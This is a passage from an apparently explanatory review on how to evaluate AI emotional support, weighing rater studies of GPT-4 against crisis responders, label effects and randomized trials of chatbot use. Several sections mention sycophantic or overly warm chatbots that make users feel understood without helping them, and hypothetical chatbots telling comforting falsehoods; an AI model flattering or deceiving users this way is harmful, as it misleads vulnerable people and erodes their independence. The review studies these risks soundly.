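The 556 participants read one human and one AI reply side by side, rated the compassion of each from 1 to 5, and picked the better one. In the third experiment, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. Participants who didn't know the source picked the AI reply 74% of the time.

The volunteers were trained to talk to callers by telephone, where they can hear a voice, ask a question and wait for the answer. Here they wrote one message to a person they would never hear from. Raters also found the hand-picked online workers no less compassionate than the crisis responders, so either the training adds little to a written message or the task gave the volunteers no chance to use it. The experiments support the claim that GPT-4 writes better single messages than five crisis-line volunteers,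 but they don't show that it would do the volunteers' job better.

Some of the questions also favoured a chatbot. In the fourth experiment, participants rated how validating each reply was, using items that covered agreeing with the person as well as accepting their feelings. GPT-4 scored 3.54 and the responders 3.24, but a trained responder may deliberately avoid agreeing with the person.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of human writers matters. In one study, five undergraduate assistants had each written 40 replies, and participants rated the AI replies 0.83 points more empathic on a seven-point scale. In the next study, the human replies came from the crisis responders and hand-picked writers in Ovsyannikova's project, and the AI lead fell to 0.18. The change of writers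 may not explain the whole drop, because the accounts also changed. Half of the new ones described happy events, for which Ovsyannikova and colleagues had found a smaller AI lead. Still, assistants who each had to write 40 sympathetic replies probably did not show human empathy at its best.

Effect sizes from different designs are also hard to compare. Ovsyannikova's first experiment reports a d of 0.73 for a gap of 0.58 points, because the researchers divided the gap by the spread of the differences between each participant's two average scores. Dividing by the spread of the average scores themselves would give 1.04. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* reports a d of 0.41 for a gap of 0.44 points between single ratings of relationship advice. In points, the first gap is about a third larger than the second, which readers can see only if papers report the points as well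 as d.

### Length, turns and repetition

Shi and colleagues had people describe an emotional experience to a stranger or a chatbot in a five-minute text exchange. Human listeners and chatbots got the same instructions, including a limit of three or four sentences per message. The chatbots averaged 57 words per turn and the human listeners 15.

A 57-word message has room to acknowledge a feeling, paraphrase the problem and ask a question, while a 15-word message typed under time pressure has room for perhaps one of these. If a developer wants to know whether the model understands people better, the model and the humans should write messages of the same length, and the humans should have enough time to think. It's better to ask the model for 50 words than to trim a longer reply, because trimming may remove the best sentence. But if the developer wants to know which service to offer at two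 in the morning, speed and length are part of the service, and matching them would make the test less realistic.

People also wrote more to the chatbot, 29 words per turn compared with 21 to a human listener, so the chatbot had more to respond to. Studies of single replies avoid this problem because the chatbot and the human answer the same message.

However, a study that rates only single replies can't detect repetition from one reply to the next. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted the language of 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones into ten tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing. The AI replies, which came from six models, were highly formulaic and tended to follow a common sequence of tactics. A bystander who reads one such reply may find it attentive, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot every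 evening for a week might be able to predict its next sentence.

### What a label does to the score

In Ovsyannikova's second and third experiments, half the participants saw who had written each reply. Knowing the author more than halved the AI's lead, from 0.65 to 0.27 points against the hand-picked writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the crisis responders.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of who people think wrote a reply. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across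 different models, reply lengths and delays, and came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

Participants also gave lower ratings to "human" replies that they suspected AI had helped with, although nobody had suggested this to them. *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, a university summary of the research in Neuroscience News, reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once.

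Because AI wrote every reply, Rubin's studies can't show whether AI or people write better ones, but they help explain why honest labels shrink the AI's lead. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project, reports a label effect of d = 0.34 in the first study. If that effect applied generally and could be subtracted from the pooled 0.55, an openly labelled AI reply would keep a lead of about 0.21 over an openly labelled human one and win about 56% of comparisons instead of 65%. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which recipients felt equally heard by AI and people when the labels were accurate, which is roughly what this subtraction would predict.

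*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* varied the true author and the stated author separately. The researchers took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five pieces. They were told that a human had written all five, that an AI had written all five, or nothing about the author. The average ratings can be used to compare hiding the source with stating it truthfully.

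| Quality | AI lead with no label | AI lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Understanding the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Seeming to share the feelings | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Wanting to engage with the person | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The AI label probably lowers ratings, but the effect is small enough for an experiment to miss. The researchers found no significant effect in this experiment, using a strict threshold, but all eight averages (four qualities for each kind of text) were between 0.04 and 0.22 points lower under the AI label than under the human one. Many participants had hardly noticed the label, and the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 for misremembering it. When a second experiment repeated the label on every page, the AI label significantly lowered both overall quality, by 0.31 points, and shared feeling, by 0.33.

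Differences between raters make differences between texts easier to miss. In the first experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between texts, apart from the average gap between AI and human texts, accounted for 19% to 22%, and the other half was noise. A rater's general generosity therefore affected a score more than the particular text did.

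Some raters are harsher than others, and this affects the two comparisons differently. Nearly everyone rated both AI and human texts, so a harsh rater lowered both scores and left the gap between them unchanged. But each person saw only one label, so the label comparison included all the differences between generous and harsh raters. Measuring a label effect precisely therefore requires many more raters, and adding texts won't help much.

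### Recipients who chose their listener

Ovsyannikova's raters were bystanders who had no need for comfort. In their last study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose a human or an AI to respond to each. People chose a human 58% of the time. They later received one reply from each source they had chosen, labelled as human or AI, and rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher for both empathy and making them feel heard. Wenger and colleagues call this combination of preferring humans and rating AI higher the "AI empathy choice paradox".

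The evidence for the paradox is incomplete because participants always got the source they had asked for. They may have brought the AI problems it handles well and saved the harder ones for a person. We don't know how they would have rated the AI if they had asked for a person and got the AI instead.

Shi and colleagues filled that gap in two experiments with 944 people who shared an experience. Each person first said whether they would rather talk to an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a listener at random and told them which kind it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

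Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated the conversation 0.72 points higher for empathy and 1.22 points higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did not score significantly higher for empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. But those who got the AI were still 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human, so the paper's title slightly overstates its result.

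The chatbot's words don't seem to explain the difference. An LLM judge rated the AI equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted AI support, although such a judge could miss subtle changes.

It's less clear that the choice itself made the difference. People who choose AI already think better of it, and the researchers couldn't assign that attitude at random. If getting their choice made people happier with a conversation, those who wanted a human and got one should also have been happier than those who wanted AI and got a human, but they weren't. Existing attitudes to AI therefore look like a better explanation than the pleasure of getting one's choice.

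The make-up of the panel can decide the result. Suppose the AI leads by 0.72 points among people who want AI support and has no lead among everyone else. The same chatbot would then lead by 0.47 points on a panel where 65% want AI support and by 0.22 points where 30% do. An evaluator should ask about this preference before the conversation and report the two groups separately.

The share of people who want AI depends on which human they would otherwise get. Between 63% and 76% of Shi's participants chose AI when the alternative was an anonymous stranger. A separate study didn't specify a stranger and let people pick more than one option. For personal issues, 82% picked a human and 25% picked AI.

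### How preferences move with use

After the five-minute conversations, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the group sizes they report show that 68% of the AI group had wanted AI beforehand, so the share rose only two points. In the group who talked to a person, the share who wanted AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap seems to come from people discovering that a stranger was less judgmental than they had feared. The questions before and after the conversation were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.

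A longer study with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
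|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same month and hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't explain the shift. The open-ended group moved toward AI nearly as much as the personal group, though only about a tenth of its conversations involved emotional support. However, the open-ended group's decline in choosing humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

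At the start, the personal group was already 11 points more likely to choose AI than the non-personal group, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in groups of over 300. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis, and perhaps different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for initial preference, but this adjustment can't fully correct for uneven dropout. They also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

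Even so, recipients' attitudes can change. A chatbot's ratings could rise from one year to the next because its users have got used to confiding in AI. Randomly assigning some newcomers to rate either the old or the new version would help evaluators tell whether the model has improved or its users have become more receptive.

### The crowd and the placebo

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton offers a less flattering explanation of the AI's lead. When many people independently guess a cow's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is closer than most individual guesses. Thornton argues that something similar happens when a model learns from the writing of vast numbers of people. He told the Association for Psychological Science that the process "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses".

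Suppose five friends reply to the man who failed his nursing exam. One gives advice he didn't ask for, one talks about her own driving test, one makes a joke, one is too brief, and one tells him to cheer up. Each also says they're sorry and that it must hurt. Blending the five replies keeps the sympathy they share and loses most of the mistakes. The blend would probably beat each friend's reply in a rating study, but that would be an odd reason to call it more empathic than people.

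The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found fits this account but doesn't prove it. Developers also train models on people's preferences, which could produce the same well-liked formula without any averaging. Researchers could test Thornton's argument directly by having an editor combine several people's replies into one and asking raters to compare it with the AI's reply. If the AI's lead disappears, the original studies were comparing the combined writing of many people with replies written by individuals.

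Crowd wisdom is a good explanation of why raters like warm AI replies, but a weaker one when a model catches something most people overlook, because a blend keeps what most people noticed. If four of the five friends missed the lie about the results, the blend would be warm but would also miss the shame.

Thornton's second analogy is with placebos, which have no active ingredient but can still make patients feel better. He suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as medicine may relieve a patient's pain, but only by misleading them. Likewise, a chatbot's reply might comfort the man because it sounds as though somebody cares, when nobody does.

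The best reply starts with the recipient. In *In praise of empathic AI*, written before Thornton's article, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask how a chatbot's expressions make people feel, and propose that they could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. Wenger and colleagues add that AI doesn't tire and is available to people who have nobody else to ask. Their results also weaken the charge of deception, since participants knew which replies came from an AI and still felt more heard by it.

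But knowing that a reply came from an AI may not remove every false impression. Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had, by an average of 0.78 points in the second study. They may have been judging the text as if a person had written it. Or some of the comfort may have depended on feeling that someone had made an effort for them, and this is the possibility that should worry Thornton. Researchers could ask recipients whether they think the chatbot cares how they feel, and check whether those who say no are comforted as much as those who say yes.

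### Whether to hide the source

An evaluator who compares AI with people has to decide whether to tell raters which responses came from AI. Hiding the source helps keep raters' beliefs about AI from affecting their scores. Rubin's participants scored text from the same source differently because of these beliefs, which vary from person to person. In Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, the researcher Cheryl Wakslak says that people who feel more positively about AI mark it down less. If raters can see the labels, a developer could mistake a change in public opinion for a change in the model.

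The case for showing the source is that the value of a supportive message depends on more than its wording. If a man's grandmother writes "thinking of you" on a card, he learns that she remembered him and took the trouble to write. He learns much less from the same words sent by his dentist's mailing system, and it would be strange to call his disappointment a bias. Desmond Ong, who worked with Goldenberg and others on the review of AI empathy, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds relationships they can turn to later. A chatbot's reply doesn't guarantee such a relationship. People who use a chatbot also normally know that it is one, so a blind test measures an experience that few of them will have.

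Both positions are right, but about different questions. Blinding is appropriate when a study judges the words themselves, but not when it judges what the recipient gets from them. A blind test of the words therefore doesn't show that people would be better off with the chatbot.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Which wording seems more empathic? | Raters who don't know the source compare replies of similar length |
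| How much does believing in a human author add? | Recipients get the same text with labels assigned at random |
| Which source makes people feel better supported in practice? | Recipients get a randomly assigned source with its true label and its usual length |
| For whom is AI the better listener? | Recipients state a preference first, and then get a source at random |
| Whom would people turn to? | People choose freely, and the question says which human is available |

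Blinding can also fail. Since suspicion of AI help lowers ratings, researchers should ask raters at the end of a blind study to guess the source. If most guess correctly, the study wasn't blind.

The human side of the comparison needs as much care as the label. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot may look harmful beside one alternative and helpful beside another, just as a drug can work better than a placebo but worse than an existing treatment. For the man who failed his exam, the realistic alternative may be lying awake if it is midnight, or talking to his sister if it is lunchtime. None of these studies tested that second comparison.

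Comparisons that truthfully tell recipients whether support came from AI or a human also need more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.55 between two groups of recipients, a researcher needs about 52 people in each. If true labels reduce d to 0.21, the researcher needs about 356 in each, and still more to report results separately for people who wanted AI and those who didn't.

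## Weighing ratings against what happens to the person helped

Outcomes are the natural check on ratings when a model may notice more than its raters do. Anyone who rates support, including the recipient, has to recognise good support before giving it a high score, but an outcome measure works even if nobody recognises it. A beginner who can't judge a grandmaster's moves can still see who won the game. Likewise, if people who confide in one chatbot sleep better and reconcile with their families more often than people who confide in another, an evaluator can count that in the first chatbot's favour even if every rater found its replies odd.

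A chess game has one result, though, whereas an evaluator has to choose how long after the conversation to look.

| When | What to measure | For the man who failed his exam |
|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | Feeling heard | Does he think the chatbot understood him? |
| Just afterwards | Mood | Is he less upset than when he started typing? |
| After some weeks | Symptoms | Is he sleeping, and is he less anxious? |
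| After some months | Relationships and behaviour | Has he told his sister, and did he resit the exam? |

The early measures are quick to collect and fairly easy to connect with the reply. But feeling heard is still a rating, and a better mood may not last until morning. The later measures matter more to the man but are harder to trace to the reply. Evaluators mostly collect the early measures and hope that they predict the later ones. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades testing whether they do for human therapists.

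### Whose ratings predict improvement

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Therapist empathy correlated with client outcome at 0.28, so it is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy did. The previous edition of the review (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) gives a separate correlation for each type of measure.

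| Who or what measured the therapist's empathy | Correlation with outcome | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observers | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapists themselves | 0.20 | 11 |
| Tests of empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

An evaluator who wants to predict outcomes should therefore give the recipient's judgement the most weight. However, clients' ratings predicted outcomes only slightly better than observers' ratings, and the difference could be due to chance. The observers also often worked from recordings of sessions, which contain far more than the single written reply an online worker sees.

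Clients' empathy ratings may also predict outcomes better partly because clients often fill in both the empathy and the outcome questionnaires. If a habit of giving rosy answers accounted for 15% of the variation in each set of scores, that habit alone would produce a correlation of 0.15. Some studies measured outcome by client satisfaction, which overlaps with empathy. Clients who are already getting better may also give their therapist the credit. Elliott and colleagues accept that correlations can't settle whether empathy causes improvement.

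Helpers are poor judges of their own empathy. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' ratings of the doctor's empathy were related to their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation, while doctors' ratings of their own empathy were not. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12.

Therapy by text message or email is closer to what a chatbot does, but ratings of the relationship predict outcome less dependably there. Flückiger (2018) reports that the alliance, the working partnership between client and therapist, predicts outcome across more than 300 studies, including studies of internet therapy. But *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, found that relationship ratings were related to symptom change in only 8 of 13 interventions. In three programmes from one research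 group, the correlations were 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10, none significant.

Most of these correlations don't distinguish a client who gets on unusually well with a therapist from a therapist who gets on well with clients in general, and an evaluator of chatbots needs to keep the two apart. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* separates them. Young clients who reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients did were more likely to have a good outcome, but therapists whom several clients rated highly were no more likely to get good outcomes than other therapists.

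Comparing two models by their average scores is like comparing two therapists who each have thousands of clients. If the result for young clients held for chatbots, a model averaging 4.4 might help people no more than one averaging 4.1, even though the people who gave either model a 5 did better than those who gave it a 3. A single study of alliance ratings can't establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that a correlation between ratings and outcomes among users also holds across models.

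### Whether noticing more means helping more

The correlation of 0.08 for empathic accuracy gives little reason to expect that a perceptive model will be a helpful one. Based on this result, Elliott and colleagues advised therapists not to assume that they are mind readers.

But the tests behind that number were crude. Therapists typically filled in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, and researchers compared the two sets of answers. A therapist could predict that a client would tick "often tense" and still not notice when the client's voice changed. At the time, nobody had compared outcomes with therapists' scores on a test of how well they followed a client's feelings from moment to moment.

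Later researchers asked about feelings after each session. Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues found in *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* that when therapists misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms at the next session. In *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023), a study of 81 clients and 50 therapists, clients rated sessions higher when the therapist had judged their negative emotions accurately. That link depended on how often the therapist explored the client's experience, but not on how often the therapist gave direction.

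Accuracy probably does help, provided the helper uses it to invite the person to talk. The pointed reply to the exam message began its guess about shame with "I wonder if", which lets the man disagree. A model that told him flatly that he was ashamed would be just as perceptive but might help him less. No one has run the equivalent study with chatbots, and the results may differ because a therapist who guesses wrong can see the client's face and take the guess back.

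Exploration also can't mean using a set technique, such as a therapist reflecting back what the client has said. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found virtually no relation between the presence of such reflections and any sign of effectiveness, whether in the session, just after it or at the end of treatment.

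A panel could therefore count reflections with near-perfect reliability and learn nothing about whether they helped anyone. However, the analysis did not consider how well the therapist made each reflection. In one transcript, a therapist wrongly guesses how a client criticises herself and continues despite signs that she is about to disagree, which causes a small rupture. That attempt would count the same as a good reflection.

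### How unreliable ratings hide a real link

An evaluator who correlates empathy ratings with users' outcomes will often get a small number. Before concluding that empathy doesn't matter, the evaluator should work out how small the number would be if it did matter. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, and the attenuation formula says by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

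Suppose the true correlation between the quality of support and the outcome is 0.5, which would be very high for this field. Suppose also that one lay rater scores each conversation with a reliability of 0.27, the single-rater figure for lay judgements of reframing in Chi and colleagues' study of personas, and that the outcome questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. The expected correlation between the ratings and the questionnaire scores is then 0.5 × √(0.27 × 0.80), or about 0.23. Even if quality completely determined outcomes, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.46.

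Averaging several raters' scores recovers much of the loss. The last column gives the number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| Lay raters per conversation | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 143 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 48 |

The correlation between accuracy and outcome in the therapy research may have been only 0.08 because the accuracy tests were unreliable. If the true correlation was 0.30 and the outcome measures had a reliability of 0.80, then by the formula the tests would have needed a reliability of about 0.09 to lower the correlation that far. Few published tests are that unreliable, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, although with only five results, chance could be a large part of it.

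Using the formula in reverse, by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, is riskier. With reliabilities of 0.27 and 0.80, a chance correlation of 0.15 becomes an estimated true correlation of 0.32. The correction also accounts only for random error, so it can't recover a correlation hidden by a bias that all the raters share.

### Trials of AI support

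A correlation, even a corrected one, cannot show that a change which raises ratings will also help people. To show that, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of support and track how they do.

The most encouraging trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who either used Therabot or joined a waiting list. Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

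Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating. These percentages measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. If depression had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot itself would account for about 31 of the 51 points.

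Therabot's users also rated it well, reporting that they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. Ratings and outcomes were both good, but the trial can't show whether ratings predict outcomes, because the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate. Testing that would require a trial with at least two versions of the support.

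In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a 28-day study of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Shi and colleagues used the same study to track preferences for AI. It compared nine conditions, which differed in topic and in whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT. People who were assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

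Both differences are tiny compared with the standard deviation of participants' loneliness at the start, which was 0.77. They are also a little suspect because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day. The assigned topic affected how long they talked, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can distort the comparison.

In the same trial, people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the trial didn't randomise how much people used it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it, because everyone had it.

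*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but the problem group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

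People who act on advice presumably think well of it, so they seem to have approved of the advice without benefiting from it. But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which makes the 75.6% less impressive. And since everyone talked to a chatbot, the two conversations may have helped equally or not at all. The safest conclusion is that a single session about a problem did no more lasting good than a chat about hobbies.

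### Where ratings and outcomes came apart

The same institute took part in the trial that bears most directly on ratings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while the cold ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults a version and either emotional topics or British politics to discuss with it for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

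| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0 to 100) | +7.4 | No clear difference (+0.6) |
| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How well it understood them (0 to 100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | No clear difference (+0.2) | −4.3 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | No difference (0.00) | −0.06 |

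People felt considerably better understood by the warm versions but were no healthier. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial is unlikely to have missed more than a trivial average benefit. The result for social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was nearly as precise and also showed no clear effect.

The warm versions probably didn't understand people any better, because the researchers had changed the model's manner and not its ability to read emotions. Even participants whose version had no memory of earlier conversations rated the warm versions 13 points higher out of 100 on how much the model remembered about them, so a friendly manner can evidently make a model seem more attentive than it is.

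However, recipients' ratings of helpfulness matched the results for emotional health in both comparisons. Users didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and they found emotional conversations less helpful than political ones. These are only two comparisons, and people may have rated political conversations as helpful because they learned facts from them. Still, an evaluator who wants ratings to give some indication of outcomes should ask "Did this help?" as well as "Did you feel understood?"

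The gap between ratings also narrowed with time, with the warm versions' lead in engagement falling from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People with warm versions reported more sadness each week at the end of their conversations and had a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

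Users' ratings of a chatbot may also miss its effects on their other relationships. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives its main finding. The researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal decision that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers asked people how well they felt the AI understood them and how satisfied they were with their social lives. A developer who asked only the first question could release a chatbot that made users feel understood but less satisfied with their social lives.

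These trials seem to conflict with the therapy research, where clients who feel understood tend to do better. Feeling understood may be partly a result of getting better, in which case producing the feeling directly would not help. Therapy clients also have clinical problems and talk for an hour, while most of Kirk's participants were members of the public with less room to improve. Or feeling understood may help only when the person really is understood. Elliott and colleagues considered it unethical to assign clients at random to unempathic therapists, but researchers can assign people to equally warm chatbots that differ in how accurately they understand people, which would separate the last explanation from the others.

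### Objections to relying on outcomes

Outcomes are slow to measure. A developer may release several versions of a model during one four-week trial, leaving results that describe a system no longer in use. The best answer is to test features, such as warmth, instead of versions. Kirk's result about warmth will still be informative after people stop using Llama-3.1, as long as somebody occasionally checks that people respond to newer models in the same way.

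Outcomes also depend on much besides the chatbot, such as a sick relative or a bad manager. Random assignment balances these influences across groups on average. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial among US college students that tested whether Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, raised well-being or prevented it from falling. Without a comparison group, an app that kept students' well-being steady through a hard term would appear to have had no effect.

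Even with random assignment, a trial needs many participants to overcome the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 people in each. They can greatly reduce that number by also measuring the outcome at the start and adjusting for it. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88. If the correlation is about the same, adjusting for initial loneliness removes 77% of the variation in final loneliness and cuts the number needed to roughly 350 per group.

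The objection that most outcomes are self-reported is harder to answer. Someone who gives a chatbot a generous rating may fill in a well-being questionnaire just as generously, especially after guessing what the researchers hope for. Standard symptom questionnaires at least don't mention the chatbot. Researchers can also record behaviour, but they have to interpret it. Kirk and colleagues treated choosing to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI as a sign of attachment, and 44% of participants did so. People with the coldest versions also said goodbye fairly often, and 16% of those with the single coldest version felt worse afterwards. Some of them may have said goodbye out of politeness or as a last attempt to get a friendly answer.

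The most serious objection is that judging by outcomes can reward comfort at the expense of honesty or independence. Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, describe this problem in therapy. In exposure therapy, anxious clients face what they fear. A therapist who shares too much of a client's fear may offer constant reassurance, which calms the client in the moment but confirms the belief that they couldn't have coped alone. If a man with a fear of dogs leaves the park with his therapist's approval, a measure of his mood that afternoon would make the session look successful.

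In the advice trial, people who discussed a problem had temporarily lower well-being than people who discussed their hobbies. Optimising a chatbot for users' mood straight after a conversation would therefore favour changing the subject when someone mentions a problem.

Measuring outcomes later detects the harm in cases where comfort does harm only after a delay. The man in the park will still be afraid of dogs in six months, and his symptom scores will show it. If a chatbot helps the other man keep up his lie about the exam, his anxiety may fall for a few weeks and return when his sister finds out.

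Some comforting falsehoods never lead to a bad outcome for the person who believes them. A chatbot might persuade someone who failed an exam that the examiners cheated him, and he might live more happily with that belief for the rest of his life. An outcome questionnaire would not detect the falsehood, so evaluators who think he is entitled to the truth have to make honesty a separate requirement and check the replies for it, even when users are doing well. The same applies to users' independence, although researchers can measure part of it by asking whether people have stopped turning to friends.

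### How to weight the evidence for three decisions

Developers should rely mostly on ratings when choosing between two similar versions of a model, because a trial is unlikely to detect any difference in outcomes. If the versions differ by 0.02 standard deviations in their effect on symptoms, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 if it measured symptoms well at the start. The most useful ratings come from recipients randomly assigned to a version, who should rate how helpful it was as well as how understood they felt.

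The ratings should also come from more than one conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) offers a practical design. People sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days and answered questions after each session, and the groups differed only in the information the chatbot had about them. Five days may still be too short, because much of the warm versions' lead in Kirk's trial disappeared over twenty sessions.

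Ratings should not carry that weight if the new version is warmer, more agreeable or talks more about itself. In Kirk's trial, a 10-point gain in feeling understood came with a gain of at most 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health. A developer who sees a similar rise in ratings after a change of tone should expect about as little benefit, and check users' dependence and time spent with other people before adopting the change.

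Before releasing a support product, a developer needs evidence from both ratings and user outcomes, and a good result on one should not make up for a failure on the other. The developer needs a randomised trial lasting several weeks that compares the product with whatever users would otherwise do, which may be nothing. The trial should report how many people got clearly worse as well as the average change, since an average of zero can hide benefit to some people and harm to others.

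Even a large trial provides little information about rare disasters. None of the 2,302 participants in the advice trial reported harmful or distressing content, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of participants, or 0.13%. That would be 1,300 people among a million users. A filter also replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them, and without it 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. Clinicians' ratings of replies to suicidal or psychotic users are therefore essential, and a bad result there should stop a release however good the average outcome is.

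A clinical claim, such as that a chatbot treats depression, should depend almost entirely on outcomes. Researchers should study people who have the condition, choose a measure of symptoms in advance, and follow up after the treatment ends. A waiting list is an acceptable comparison for a first trial, but people on it know they are getting no treatment. A later trial should compare the chatbot with an existing treatment or with an equally friendly chatbot that doesn't deliver the therapy. Ratings can help explain why people kept using the product or stopped, but they can't replace measures of symptoms, because Kirk's participants felt more understood but didn't get better.

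US law also treats such claims differently. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate a chatbot advertised for depression but not the same chatbot offered as company. For computerised behavioural therapy, FDA regulations require clinical data that validate the therapy as the device delivers it, and a high empathy score from any rater would not meet that requirement.

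## Using a language model as the judge

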